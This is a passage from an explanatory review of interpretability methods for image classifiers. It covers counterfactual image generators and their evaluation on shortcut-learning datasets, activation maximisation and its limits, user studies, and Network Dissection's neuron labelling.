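Changes to the tag and to the eyebrows can both produce a high flip rate, so Bender and colleagues add a survival test. They train a copy of the classifier, from new random starting weights, to reproduce the original's outputs. The survival rate, which they call the non-adversarial rate, is the share of successful flips that also change the copy's prediction. The copy should inherit the reliance on the tag but not the quirks that depend on the original's exact weights. The test is informative but not conclusive, because both networks could share a quirk or the copy could imitate the original poorly on an unusual image.

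Two further measures describe the edits. An auxiliary network or the known structure of the data supplies a list of features, such as the 40 facial attributes in CelebA, and the amount by which each one changed. Sparsity is

1 − (average of the other changes) / (largest change)

If four features change by 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.04, the last three average 0.08 and the sparsity is 0.9. The diversity of two counterfactuals for the same picture is one minus the cosine similarity of their lists of changes. It is 0 if both alter only the tag, and 1 if one alters only the tag and the other only the cheeks.

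The last measure is whether the explanations help to repair the classifier. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, describe the repair loop in detail. The software makes counterfactuals for the training images, and a teacher judges whether each edit changed the feature that defines the label. If the man has acquired a tag but still isn't smiling, the loop adds the new picture to the training data with the label "not smiling". Retraining on many such pictures weakens the link between tags and smiles. The gain is the share of errors that the repair removes:

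gain = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (error rate before)

On this measure, an improvement from 60 to 80 per cent accuracy is a gain of 50 per cent, because it halves the error rate. The test images do not have the artificial correlation between tags and smiles.

The teacher, or "user", in the June 2025 experiments is a simulated oracle with privileged knowledge of the task, and it never overlooks a faint tag or misreads an odd picture. Bender and colleagues argue that this makes the experiments reproducible and avoids rewarding explanations that merely match what people expect. But the gain then measures how much usable information the images contain, and a person might extract less of it.

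### The copyright-tag experiment

For the main test, Bender and colleagues added a copyright tag to the bottom right corner of CelebA portraits so that it correlated with smiling. They trained an 18-layer convolutional network (ResNet-18) and a vision transformer on these images, then applied DiME, ACE, FastDiME and SCE to both classifiers. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Classifier | Method | Flip rate | Flips that survive | Sparsity | Diversity | Gain |
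|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | DiME | 88.5 | 12.4 | 4.3 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| ResNet-18 | ACE | 34.0 | 55.9 | 29.3 | 1.8 | 37.8 |
| ResNet-18 | FastDiME | 57.5 | 14.8 | 7.9 | 0.1 | 8.3 |
| ResNet-18 | SCE | 94.0 | 100.0 | 72.5 | 30.9 | 69.6 |
| Transformer | DiME | 90.0 | 15.6 | 5.2 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| Transformer | ACE | 59.0 | 54.6 | 64.8 | 0.5 | 16.0 |
| Transformer | FastDiME | 75.0 | 10.7 | 7.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
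| Transformer | SCE | 66.5 | 63.9 | 95.1 | 22.7 | 30.9 |

DiME flipped 88.5 per cent of ResNet-18's decisions, but the copy shared only 12.4 per cent of those flips. About 11 per cent of DiME's attempts therefore produced a shared flip, compared with 19 per cent for ACE, 9 per cent for FastDiME and 94 per cent for SCE. Among the three older methods, the higher the flip rate, the smaller the gain, for both classifiers.

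The older methods did much better on ordinary CelebA smiles without the tag, where 98 per cent of ACE's flips, 91 per cent of DiME's and 78 per cent of FastDiME's survived. ACE also outperformed SCE, which flipped only 81 per cent of decisions, and 92.6 per cent of those flips survived. High flip rates on ordinary smiles therefore don't show that a method would expose a shortcut.

Bender and colleagues compared their own method, SCE, with its rivals, and one of their measures, the survival test, may favour it. SCE searches for edits using a network that imitates the classifier, and the survival test uses another such network. Edits that work on one may be more likely to work on the other for reasons unrelated to the tag. The gain is less affected by this problem because it depends on how a retrained classifier performs on test images.

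The gains also vary between experiments. In October 2025, Bender, Delzer and colleagues repeated the repair on 1,000 tagged portraits and measured accuracy averaged over smiling and unsmiling faces with and without the tag. The original classifier scored about 51 per cent. Repair with SCE raised this to 79.6 per cent and repair with ACE to 79.4, so the large gap between the two methods in June had almost disappeared. DiME reached 62.1 per cent and FastDiME 60.6, no better than the 63.1 per cent reached by augmenting the data with random diffusion edits made without using the classifier.

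They also replaced the oracle with a human teacher in one experiment on an artificial dataset of squares. The human's judgements improved the classifier, though less than the oracle's did. A teacher that accepted or rejected images at random reduced the classifier to chance performance. This is some evidence that the loop can work with a real user, but judging squares is much easier than judging medical images.

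### Tissue samples and artificial squares

Camelyon17 is a collection of microscope images of tissue, some of it cancerous. Bender and colleagues selected images so that the malignant samples came from one hospital and the benign ones from another. A classifier could therefore learn to identify the hospital, for example from the way its laboratory stains tissue, instead of learning to recognise cancer.

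DiME had the highest flip rate, 93.0 per cent, but only 44.6 per cent of its flips survived, and the repair made the classifier slightly worse, with a gain of −3.8 per cent. FastDiME flipped 77.5 per cent of decisions, 60.0 per cent of those flips survived, and the gain was 16.3 per cent. ACE flipped 56.5 per cent, of which 29.2 per cent survived, and the gain was 7.0 per cent. SCE had the lowest flip rate, 53.0 per cent, but all its flips survived and it had the largest gain, 22.0 per cent. It still produced no counterfactual for nearly half of the images, and most of the classifier's errors remained after the repair.

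The Square dataset allows a more controlled test. Each image contains a small square on a plain background, and the correct label depends on the brightness of the square. The background's brightness correlates with it and covers far more pixels, so the classifier learns to use the background. Bender and colleagues removed each component of SCE in turn:

| Version of SCE | Flip rate (%) | Flips that survive (%) | Gain (%) |
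|---|---|---|---|
| Without the diffusion model | 48.5 | 41.4 | 32.8 |
| Without the sparsity steps | 100.0 | 93.6 | 68.7 |
| Without smoothing | 2.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Without locking | 98.0 | 89.0 | 89.9 |
| Full method | 100.0 | 96.1 | 93.4 |

Smoothing is essential here mainly because the search rarely finds a flip without it. Bender and colleagues explain that other methods get stuck on flat stretches or in local minima of the classifier's score. With so few flips, the 50 per cent survival rate without smoothing is weak evidence that smoothing prevents quirks. The diffusion model makes a clearer difference to survival, so realism helps, though it is not sufficient. Locking raised diversity from 7.4 to 95.5 per cent but added little to the gain, perhaps because this classifier has only one shortcut to find.

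Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, reran the four methods and combined flipping and survival into a single rate. SCE scored 36.0 per cent on Square, far below its June result, but none of the older methods exceeded 6.5 per cent. On a blond-hair classifier, SCE scored 92.0 per cent and ACE 26.5, yet their gains were 23.4 and 19.9 per cent. SCE has an advantage in survival in all these comparisons except the one on ordinary smiles, but the size of that advantage depends heavily on the setup. Even a large advantage can bring only a slightly better repair.

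### Generators that change several features together

Survival tests cannot show which part of an edit caused the flip. If smiling people in the training photos also tend to wear more makeup, a generator may add makeup along with the smile. Both changes look natural, and the flip might survive in a copy of the classifier, even if the classifier uses only the smile or only the makeup.

*Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution* (2019) raised this objection before diffusion models became common. A generator trained only on observed data reproduces the correlations in that data and does not model what would happen if someone deliberately changed one feature. It can hide a shortcut by rarely producing the combination of features that would reveal it, as with C-VCE and bearded women.

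Guidance can make these unintended changes worse. Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, study diffusion models that edit an image according to a list of attributes. The model predicts the noise once with the list and once without it, and a weight ω exaggerates the difference:

noise = noise without list + ω · (noise with list − noise without list)

If the list contains "smiling", "male" and "young", a weight of 3 strengthens all of them, although the user wanted to change only the smile. The man may then look younger and more stereotypically masculine. Xia and colleagues instead divide the attributes into groups and give each group its own weight, so a user could set 3 for the smile and 1 for the others. They report fewer unintended changes on both natural and medical images. However, someone must specify in advance which attributes should stay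 fixed.

A different reply is to look for separate directions of change and edit along one at a time. *Explaining in Style* (2021) trains an image generator together with the classifier, so that single coordinates of the generator come to control attributes that affect the classifier. Bender and Morik's method, DiDAE, takes the embedding of the image from a large pretrained model and splits it into directions. It then calculates how far to move along a single direction v to reverse the score of a linear approximation of the classifier. For embedding z and classifier weights w, the edit is

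z′ = z − 2 · (w·z) / (w·v) · v

Suppose that w = (2, 1) and z = (1, 1), which gives a score of 3. Moving only along the first direction leads to (−2, 1), and moving only along the second leads to (1, −5). Both score −3, but the second edit is twice as long because the classifier gives that direction half the weight. Long edits can move an embedding outside the range that the image decoder handles well. Bender and Morik suggest that this is one reason why DiDAE's flips survive less often than SCE's. On blond hair, DiDAE's combined rate was 42.0 per cent, less than half of SCE's, but it made about 12 images a second, whereas SCE took about 50 seconds to make one. The directions also may not match human concepts, because when the software finds them from the data alone, they are the directions in which embeddings vary most.

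Changing several features together is sometimes correct. If a developer wants to know how an age classifier would treat the same woman at 70, the edit should probably turn her hair grey as well, because ageing causes grey hair. If the developer wants to know whether the classifier uses hair colour or wrinkles, the edit should change only one of them. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) uses a causal model of the concepts to determine what should follow from each change, and a generator to draw the result. In two example portraits that the paper's CelebA classifier labelled "young", adding glasses changed neither label, but grey hair changed the label for the man.

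This approach is only as reliable as its causal model. Bjøru and colleagues built theirs partly by asking a large language model which concepts cause which. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020) proposes a similar generator and acknowledges that the generator depends on an accurate causal graph and may fail in unknown ways. The paper concludes that the system is not suitable for deployment.

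### Many valid counterfactuals for one image

A picture usually has many counterfactuals. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) notes that, in principle, any image that changes the classification is a counterfactual, and similarity to the original determines how good it is. The choice of distance measure therefore affects which counterfactual ranks best, and a developer who sees only one may mistake one sufficient change for the classifier's whole rule.

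Methods such as DiME and ACE can produce alternatives if the developer reruns them with different random noise. The diversity scores in the copyright-tag experiment, between 0 and 2 per cent, suggest that the reruns mostly find the same edit. SCE's locking works better. For an ordinary smile classifier, Bender and colleagues show that SCE removed a "smiling" label in two ways, by covering the smile with heavy makeup and by outlining the face in black without changing the smile. For blond hair, SCE changed either the hair colour or features associated with the person's sex, and the second edit exposed a shortcut.

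SCE rarely finds more than two counterfactuals per image because it locks the regions that earlier edits changed. This makes it hard to separate features that occupy the same place, such as skin tone and wrinkles. DiDAE avoids this restriction because it can make one image per direction, but the developer then has more images to interpret.

More counterfactuals still cannot prove that a feature is irrelevant. *Relevant Irrelevance* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a loan applicant who learns that a higher income would have led to approval, but still doesn't know whether skin color also affected the decision. The paper proposes also showing "alterfactual" images, which change irrelevant features as much as possible while keeping the classifier's answer and its distance from the decision boundary the same. If a portrait's background changed completely and the score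 stayed the same, that would be evidence that the background doesn't matter for that picture.

### The model's answer and the cause of the label

Even a perfect counterfactual image describes only the classifier, not the world. Adding a copyright tag to a photo changes the smile classifier's output but not the person's expression. This distinction is obvious for copyright tags but easier to forget when the feature is scientifically plausible.

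Bender, Delzer and colleagues used an industrial dataset of 1,507 images of rat ovarian follicles, which the classifier had to sort into primordial and growing. Biologists tell the two apart by the layers of cells around the egg, but growing follicles are also usually larger. The dataset contained 776 small primordial and 459 large growing follicles, so sorting by size alone would label 82 per cent of the images correctly. Before the repair, the counterfactuals changed the follicle's size. They showed only what the classifier had learned, so a biologist who took them as evidence about follicles might wrongly conclude that size defines the stage of growth. After the repair, the counterfactuals changed the surrounding cells, and accuracy averaged over the four groups rose from 65.9 to 83.9 per cent.

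Delzer and Bender call an edit that changes the defining feature a "true" counterfactual and one that changes only a shortcut a "false" counterfactual. These terms can mislead because a "false" counterfactual may faithfully explain a flawed classifier. For example, an edit that adds a tag would faithfully explain the smile classifier.

Bjøru and colleagues make a similar distinction between the prediction and the attribute that the model tries to predict. The pixels always cause the prediction but rarely cause the attribute, since a person's age makes their face look old in a photo, not the other way around. In causal inference, a counterfactual describes what would have happened to a particular person or object under a different condition, and working that out requires a causal model of the situation. Bjøru and colleagues therefore prefer the term "contrastive explanation" for a similar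 input that gets a different prediction. This weaker notion is enough for finding shortcuts, because the classifier is the system under study and the developer can run it on any image.

### Whether the images help people find biases

Simulated users can't show whether people interpret the images correctly. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* with 240 participants and an artificial dataset whose biases they controlled. Each image shows one of two abstract animals made of blocks, Peeky or Stretchy, which differ in leg position. The training data also linked the animal type to colour and block shape, but not to background or posture.

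The researchers changed one property at a time to measure which ones the classifier used. Moving the legs flipped 41.7 per cent of predictions and changing the colour flipped 7.1 per cent. Changing the background flipped 2.6 per cent, and those flips had no consistent direction. Participants then judged whether each of five properties was relevant to the classifier. One group saw counterfactuals, a second saw image regions grouped into automatically discovered concepts, and a third saw only a grid of images sorted by the classifier's score. After exclusions, 192 participants remained.

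The counterfactual group answered 84.5 per cent of the questions correctly and the group with the simple grid 80.8 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The concept group answered 32.2 per cent correctly, worse than guessing. Counterfactuals did help with the two most influential properties, legs and colour. Everyone in the counterfactual group recognised that the legs were important, compared with 85.9 per cent of the grid group, and 82.3 per cent recognised that colour was, compared with 59.2 per cent.

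Participants who saw counterfactuals did worse on the background. Of these, 79.0 per cent correctly called it irrelevant, compared with 95.8 per cent of the grid group. The counterfactuals changed the background by an average of only 0.045, compared with 0.662 for the legs, but twelve participants noticed and concluded that the background mattered. The images came from an invertible network, which can turn its own features back into a picture, so even a close match between classifier and generator did not prevent the problem.

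In a newer study by Mertes and colleagues, 131 participants aged 18 to 29 predicted whether a classifier would label each of eight images as an ankle boot or a sneaker. The classifier mislabeled half of the images. One group saw no explanations, while the others saw counterfactuals, alterfactuals or both. The two groups that saw alterfactuals predicted the classifier's answers significantly better than the group that saw counterfactuals alone and the group that saw no explanations. They found no significant advantage for counterfactuals alone over no explanation.

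The groups' ratings of which features the classifier used did not differ significantly. Participants may have already had a good idea of how boots differ from sneakers, and the control group did well on the relevant features, so the experiment is a weak test of whether explanations reveal unexpected biases. The researchers also had to infer the correct ratings from other explanation methods, whereas Sixt and colleagues could measure the effect of each property directly.

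Neither study tested images from diffusion models, so it is unclear whether the advantages that Bender and colleagues measured for SCE carry over to people. Standard quality measures may not match people's preferences. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), which studies advice on how to change an automated decision, found a notable mismatch between the two. Satisfaction doesn't reliably show understanding either. In the shoe study, the three groups that saw explanations were about equally satisfied with them, although those with only counterfactuals were worse at predicting the classifier's output.

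## Pictures of what a neuron responds to

A counterfactual image may suggest that the smile classifier relies on the copyright tag, but it does not show which part of the network detects the tag. A developer can look for that part by examining photos or generated images that strongly activate a chosen neuron.

### The most activating photos

To find the photos that activate a neuron most, a developer runs a large set of images through the network and sorts them by the neuron's activation. A channel has a value at every position, so the developer first reduces these values to one number, for example by averaging them. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) describes looking at the top nine images as common practice.

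These images are ambiguous because a photo contains many things at once. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a neuron that responds to a picture of a bird on a branch could be detecting either the bird or the branch. Similarly, the top nine photos for a tag detector and for a smile detector could all show smiling people with tags. The dataset may not contain a photo that would show which feature the neuron detects. The top nine may also represent only one of several kinds of image that activate the neuron.

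Some researchers instead keep every image that activates the neuron above a fixed threshold. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that this makes the selection unstable. Strong activations are rare, so many of the selected images lie just above the threshold, and a small shift in the threshold can change much of the selection.

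### Gradient ascent from noise

Activation maximisation, also called feature visualisation, generates an image for the neuron instead of searching for one. If a(x) is the neuron's activation for image x, and R(x) is a penalty for unnatural images, the software looks for the image with the highest value of

a(x) − λ · R(x)

It starts with random noise and repeats the update

x ← x + ε · (∂a/∂x − λ · ∂R/∂x)

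where ε is the step size and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The first gradient shows how to change each pixel to raise the activation, and the second shows how to change it to lower the penalty. The network's weights stay fixed throughout.

*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) argues that optimisation can separate the features that activate a neuron from those that merely accompany them. Adding a smile would not increase a tag detector's activation, so the optimised image should ideally contain only lettering.

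Without a penalty (λ = 0), the result is usually noise. Nguyen and colleagues show an image that an early classifier labels "bell pepper" although no person would recognise one. This is partly because, as in counterfactual searches over pixels, tiny changes to thousands of pixels add up to a large effect. Olah and colleagues think the network's architecture also contributes, because many layers move their filters by more than one pixel at a time. If a filter is three pixels wide and moves two pixels at a time, every second pixel falls under two filter positions and the others under only one. The gradient then tends to alternate between strong and weak, and repeated steps can leave a checkerboard pattern in the image.

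One common penalty is total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels, which is multiplied by a weight λ and subtracted from the neuron's activation. Suppose that, for strips of four pixels, the activation is 3 for stripes (0, 1, 0, 1), 2 for an edge (0, 0, 1, 1) and 0 for a uniform strip. The total variations are 3, 1 and 0. Without a penalty, the stripes score highest. With λ = 1, the edge scores highest, at 2 − 1 = 1, while the stripes score 3 − 3 = 0. But if λ is above 2, both score below the uniform strip, and the optimiser returns a blank image. Olah and colleagues describe the same drawback in practice, since penalties on fine detail also suppress genuine edges.

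### Transformations, frequencies and learned priors

Random transformations also suppress noise. Before each update, the software slightly shifts, scales and rotates the image, which favours patterns that still activate the neuron after these changes. Shifting one-pixel stripes by one pixel turns 0, 1, 0, 1 into 1, 0, 1, 0, which might not activate the neuron at all, whereas a broad edge looks almost the same after a small shift. At each of 2,560 steps, Olah and colleagues shift the image by up to 16 pixels, scale it by up to 5 per cent, rotate it by up to 5 degrees, and then shift it again by up to 8 pixels.

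They also have the optimiser adjust the strengths of waves that add up to the image, from broad gradations to fine ripples, instead of individual pixels. This is the Fourier representation of the image, rescaled so that every frequency carries equal energy. A similar transformation removes the correlations between colours. Each step then changes fine detail more slowly relative to broad structure. The highest-scoring images remain the same, but the optimiser may reach a different one of the many good solutions. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether ordinary gradient ascent would arrive at similar images if it ran for long enough.

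According to Nguyen and colleagues, hand-designed remedies mostly make optimised images match the local statistics of photos. An image optimised for "bell pepper" may contain scattered pieces of pepper instead of a whole one. Perhaps the network has learned only local features, such as shiny green skin, or perhaps optimising pixels separately rarely produces a coherent object.

A learned prior makes coherent objects easier to produce. Nguyen and colleagues describe a generator network that turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a realistic image. The software optimises this list, so the result is always an image that the generator can produce. The results have more natural colours and shapes, but they are not very diverse and resemble the neuron's top nine photos.

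Olah and colleagues warn that it also becomes unclear which details come from the neuron and which from the prior. Weak constraints produce images far from anything the network normally processes, while strong ones can bring back misleading correlations, such as the one between tags and smiles.

### Diffusion guidance in DiG-IN

*DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) uses Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image diffusion model, as the prior. Its sampler adds no new noise during denoising, so the image depends only on the initial noise and on the numerical inputs that represent the text at each step. DiG-IN computes the gradient of the neuron's activation through the classifier and all the denoising steps, then adjusts these inputs to raise the activation.

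The optimisation needs a good starting prompt. A vision-language model lists the objects in the neuron's five most activating training photos, and Stable Diffusion makes eight images of each object. DiG-IN starts from the object whose images activate the neuron most on average.

For some neurons in one classifier, the best starting word was "water". Images Stable Diffusion made from this word alone activated the neurons much less than the top training photos did. After optimisation, the images activated them more than any training photo. The optimised images also showed that four "water" neurons each responded strongly to one type of water and only weakly to the images optimised for the other three.

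DiG-IN can also edit a real photo to raise or lower a neuron's activation while penalising changes to the main object. Augustin and colleagues tried this on a neuron that earlier work had linked to the background of fiddler crab photos. Raising the activation added sand, and lowering it removed sand. The classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab" changed a lot, although the crab changed very little. This is good evidence that sand affects the classifier's confidence, but not that this neuron is responsible, because sand probably changes the activations of many other neurons too.

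The method visualises one concept per neuron rather than all the concepts the neuron responds to. It could also miss a concept that Stable Diffusion cannot generate.

### The middle of the activation range

Top photos and optimised images both come from the upper end of a neuron's activation range. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* that a feature that produces only 70 per cent of the maximum activation may never appear in these images.

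Suppose a channel in the smile classifier has an activation of 4 for a copyright tag, 2 for visible teeth without a tag, and 0 otherwise. Among 10,000 new portraits, 100 have a tag, 900 have visible teeth but no tag, and 9,000 have neither. The nine photos with the highest activation will all contain tags, and an optimised image will probably contain lettering. Both correctly show what the channel responds to most strongly, but nine-tenths of the portraits that activate it have visible teeth and no tag.

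A developer working with photos can easily find varied examples by sampling from the whole range of activations. Optimisation usually produces one extreme example, and perhaps a second image for the lowest activation. Olah and colleagues get more variety by optimising several images at once and rewarding differences between them. For one neuron, the image optimised on its own had eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the neuron responded to the top of a dog's head. Some of the varied images had no eyes, and one had upward curves, so the neuron seemed to respond mostly to the texture of fur. Photos from the dataset supported this reading, including one of a spoon with a texture and colour similar to fur.

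The reward for variety can introduce unrelated details, though, and every image is still optimized for a high activation. For some neurons, the varied images also contain things with no obvious connection to each other.

### Whether networks process optimised images like photos

An optimised image for a "cat" neuron may activate it through different units than a photo of a cat does. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested this in an unmodified network in *Don't trust your eyes*. They assumed that photos of the same class activate some of the same units throughout the network because they share features, such as paws. If an optimised image explains how the network processes cats, it should activate many of those units too.

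The researchers used Inception-V1, the convolutional network that Olah and colleagues had studied. They chose neurons in the last layer, where each neuron corresponds to a known class. For each of ten randomly chosen classes, they made ten optimised images with the 2017 recipe. At each layer, they calculated the rank correlation between the activations for pairs of images, which is high when ordering the units by activation gives a similar order for both images.

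They rescaled the results to make the layers comparable, so that 1 is the average similarity between two photos of the same class and 0 is the average similarity between photos of different classes. For example, suppose these averages are 0.50 and 0.30 in one layer, and the correlation between photos and optimised images of the same class is 0.34. The rescaled value is (0.34 − 0.30) / (0.50 − 0.30) = 0.2.

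The rescaled similarity was roughly 0 throughout the first two thirds of the layers, meaning that photos of cats were about as similar to optimised cat images as to photos of pizzas or aeroplanes. Similarity rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues accept that an optimised image might differ from photos in simple features such as edges, but argue that it should resemble photos in the middle and later layers, where units are supposed to detect complex patterns and parts of objects.

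To test whether the result arises simply because optimised images are unusual, the researchers repeated the comparison with photos from two other datasets, one of which contains none of the classes the network was trained on. In all but the last few layers, same-class photos from these datasets were still much more similar to each other than the original photos were to optimised images, so an ordinary change of dataset does not explain the result.

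Geirhos and colleagues conclude that activation maximisation does not explain how networks process natural images. Their evidence is fairly narrow for such a broad claim, since it comes from one network, one visualisation procedure and neurons in the last layer. The correlation also counts every unit in a layer, including those that hardly affect the output, and compares activations position by position. A fur texture that fills an optimised image but only the centre of a photo would lower the similarity even if the same channels detected it in both.

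A picture that passes the test could still be wrong. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds only to grass in a dataset where cows always stand on grass. A realistic image of a cow on grass could pass the test but wrongly suggest that the neuron detects cows. They also showed that someone with access to a network can make the pictures of what its neurons respond to misleading, while hardly changing how the network behaves on ordinary images.

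### What the two extremes leave open

Geirhos and colleagues also asked what activation maximisation could reveal if it worked perfectly. They treat a neuron as a function f that assigns each image an activation between 0 and 1. A perfect visualisation supplies an image with the highest activation, an image with the lowest, and both activation values. From these, someone has to predict f(x) for a new image x.

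A strategy of always guessing halfway between the two values is never wrong by more than half the range. The theorem states that no strategy can guarantee a smaller maximum error for a black-box function. For any strategy and any visualisation, there is a function that fits the visualisation exactly but makes the strategy wrong by at least half the range on some image.

The proof uses simple functions. Suppose that images vary only in the opacity of the copyright tag, x, and that the visualisation gives an activation of 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. One function that fits stays at 0 until x = 0.5, then rises in a straight line to 1 at x = 1. Another rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 0.5, then stays at 1. For a half-visible tag, the first gives 0 and the second gives 1, so we can't tell from the visualisation whether the activation is nearer its minimum or its maximum, and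 any prediction is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of the functions.

Knowing that the function is a neural network does not help, because networks can represent both shapes. Knowing that the function never decreases isn't enough either. Exact prediction is possible under much stronger assumptions, for example that the activation is a linear function of a single input.

This is a worst-case result. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how often training produces neurons like their counterexamples, although they note that the functions are simple enough for a network to learn. The reasoning also applies to someone who sees only the single most activating and least activating photo, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer photos to optimised images. A set of images from the middle of the range, together with their activations, would help.

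The theorem suggests that simpler functions should be easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues found tentative support for this in data from a later human study of 84 units. People did better on units for which gradient ascent changed direction less in its first steps (rank correlation −0.36), but a broader measure of how straight the path was showed no relationship to their performance.

The pictures are still useful. Geirhos and colleagues recommend them for exploring a network but not for confirming a claim about it, and advise always combining them with photos from the dataset and other methods. If an optimised image contains lettering, the developer has a reason to test the channel on edited photos, even if the image is unrepresentative.

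### How well people predict activations

Borowski and colleagues had already measured how much these pictures help people. Their participants saw either photos or optimised images, made with the 2017 recipe, that activated a channel of Inception-V1 most and least. They then chose which of two new photos would activate the channel strongly.

In the first experiment, with 10 participants, people who saw optimised images chose correctly 82 per cent of the time, well above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. With photos, they were correct 92 per cent of the time. They were also more confident, and their correct answers came 3.7 seconds sooner on average. A second experiment, with 23 participants, varied the number of images:

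| Images shown | Correct with photos (%) | Correct with optimised images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One strongly activating image | 73 | 64 |
| Nine most and nine least activating images | 91 | 72 |

People who knew about convolutional networks did no better than those who didn't. Choosing channels for their interpretability rather than at random also made little difference.

Photos may have had an advantage because the test images were also photos. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how a network behaves on natural images. A more serious limitation is that the two test photos came from opposite ends of the activation range. The researchers chose them this way to measure the best possible performance, so the results provide little evidence about performance at intermediate activations.

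The task also doesn't test whether participants can distinguish what activates a channel from what often appears alongside it. A participant who mistook a tag detector for a smile detector would still answer correctly whenever the smiling person's portrait had the tag. High scores also don't contradict the theorem, which only rules out a guarantee that covers every possible neuron.

### Developments in 2025 and 2026

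Researchers still use the 2017 recipe, increasingly for combinations of neurons. *Probing the Probes* (2025) applies it to concept vectors, which are directions in a layer's activation space that represent concepts such as "boat". The paper reports that optimisation without random transformations still often produces noise like that in adversarial examples. *SALVE* (2025) applies activation maximisation to features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's activations using a few features from a large learned dictionary. It also uses smoothness penalties and random transformations.

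Carloni (2025), in *Human-Aligned Deep Learning*, used activation maximisation to look for shortcuts in classifiers of natural images and found the results encouraging. But on medical images, the simple version of the method gave too little insight, and a model's accuracy could rise while its optimised images became harder to interpret.

Zhou and colleagues' paper of May 2026 proposes a different goal. Instead of finding the single most activating image, they draw images from a distribution that favours high activations without excluding lower ones:

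q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β · s(x))

Here p is the distribution of natural images, s is the activation, and β sets the weight given to the activation. Among all distributions with at least a given average activation, this one has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from p.

For the channel that responds to tags and teeth, β = 1 would give a sample with 25.9 per cent tags, 31.5 per cent teeth without tags and 42.6 per cent neither. β = 2 would give 83.7 per cent tags, 13.8 per cent teeth without tags and 2.5 per cent neither. A moderate β would therefore reveal the response to teeth, which the top nine photos do not show.

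Zhou and colleagues draw these samples with a diffusion model. At each denoising step, they add the gradient of the activation, computed on an immediate estimate of the clean image similar to FastDiME's. The method avoids DiG-IN's text prompts, but it is slower and needs more memory than ordinary activation maximisation.

They tested the method on 100 features that a variant of a sparse autoencoder had found in DINOv3, a recent vision model. Four people rated, from 1 to 4, how clearly each set of four images showed a shared concept. The new method scored 2.92 on average, compared with 1.92 for MACO, a form of activation maximisation, and 1.95 for a method that optimises text prompts. Two AI models that rated the same images also rated the new method highest.

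These ratings measure plausibility more than faithfulness. Zhou and colleagues tuned each method to reach activations comparable to those of the four most activating photos, so the preferred images were not simply those that activated the neuron less. But the comparison therefore covers only the upper end of the activation range. They acknowledge that a preference for natural images may hide unnatural patterns that the model uses. Their raters did not see the most activating photos, so it remains unclear whether the new images would help people more than such photos, which outperformed optimised images in 2020.

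## Describing neurons in words, and testing the descriptions

Once a developer has pictures that activate a neuron, they still have to decide what the pictures have in common. A person can do this for one suspicious neuron, but the MLP blocks of a 12-layer vision transformer contain 36,864 of them. Researchers have therefore written software that gives each neuron a short label, such as "lettering". A label is a claim about which images activate the neuron, so it can be wrong, and testing labels has proved about as difficult as producing them.

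### Matching channels to outlined concepts

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) labelled the channels of convolutional networks by comparing them with concepts that people had already marked in images. They merged several datasets into one, Broden, which covers objects, parts, materials, textures, scenes and colours. Most of its labels apply to individual pixels.

The software runs every Broden image through the network and finds the threshold that a channel exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of all positions. It then enlarges each activation map to the size of the labels and marks the pixels above the threshold as active. For each concept, it computes the intersection over union (IoU) across the whole dataset:

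IoU = pixels that are active and show the concept / pixels that are active or show the concept

If the best concept scores above 0.04, it becomes the channel's label.

Suppose the dataset has 1,000 images of 100 × 100 pixels, or 10 million pixels in total, so 50,000 of them are active. For one channel, the counts might be:

| Concept | Pixels showing it | Also active | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lettering | 60,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 / 90,000 = 0.22 |
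| Mouth | 150,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 / 195,000 = 0.03 |
| Person | 4,000,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 / 4,020,000 = 0.01 |

The channel gets the label "lettering". More of its active pixels lie on people than on lettering, but "person" scores badly because the channel is inactive on nearly all pixels that show people. The fixed threshold also disadvantages large concepts. In this example, a concept that covered more than an eighth of all pixels could not reach 0.04 even if it contained every active pixel.

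Bau and colleagues asked people whether the labels given to channels in AlexNet, an early convolutional network, fitted the image regions that activated those channels most. They counted only channels that people could interpret. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels and 91 per cent of the labels that people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 37 per cent of the automatic labels and 82 per cent of the human ones.

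In another experiment, Bau and colleagues tested whether it makes sense to label single channels. They applied a random rotation to the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which mixed the channels together. The rest of the network could undo the rotation, so no information was lost, but the number of distinct concepts that matched a channel fell by 80 per cent. Individual channels in this network are therefore more interpretable than arbitrary combinations of them.

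The main limitation of Network Dissection is its fixed list of concepts. If nobody had outlined lettering in Broden, the channel in the example would have had no label.

### Open vocabularies

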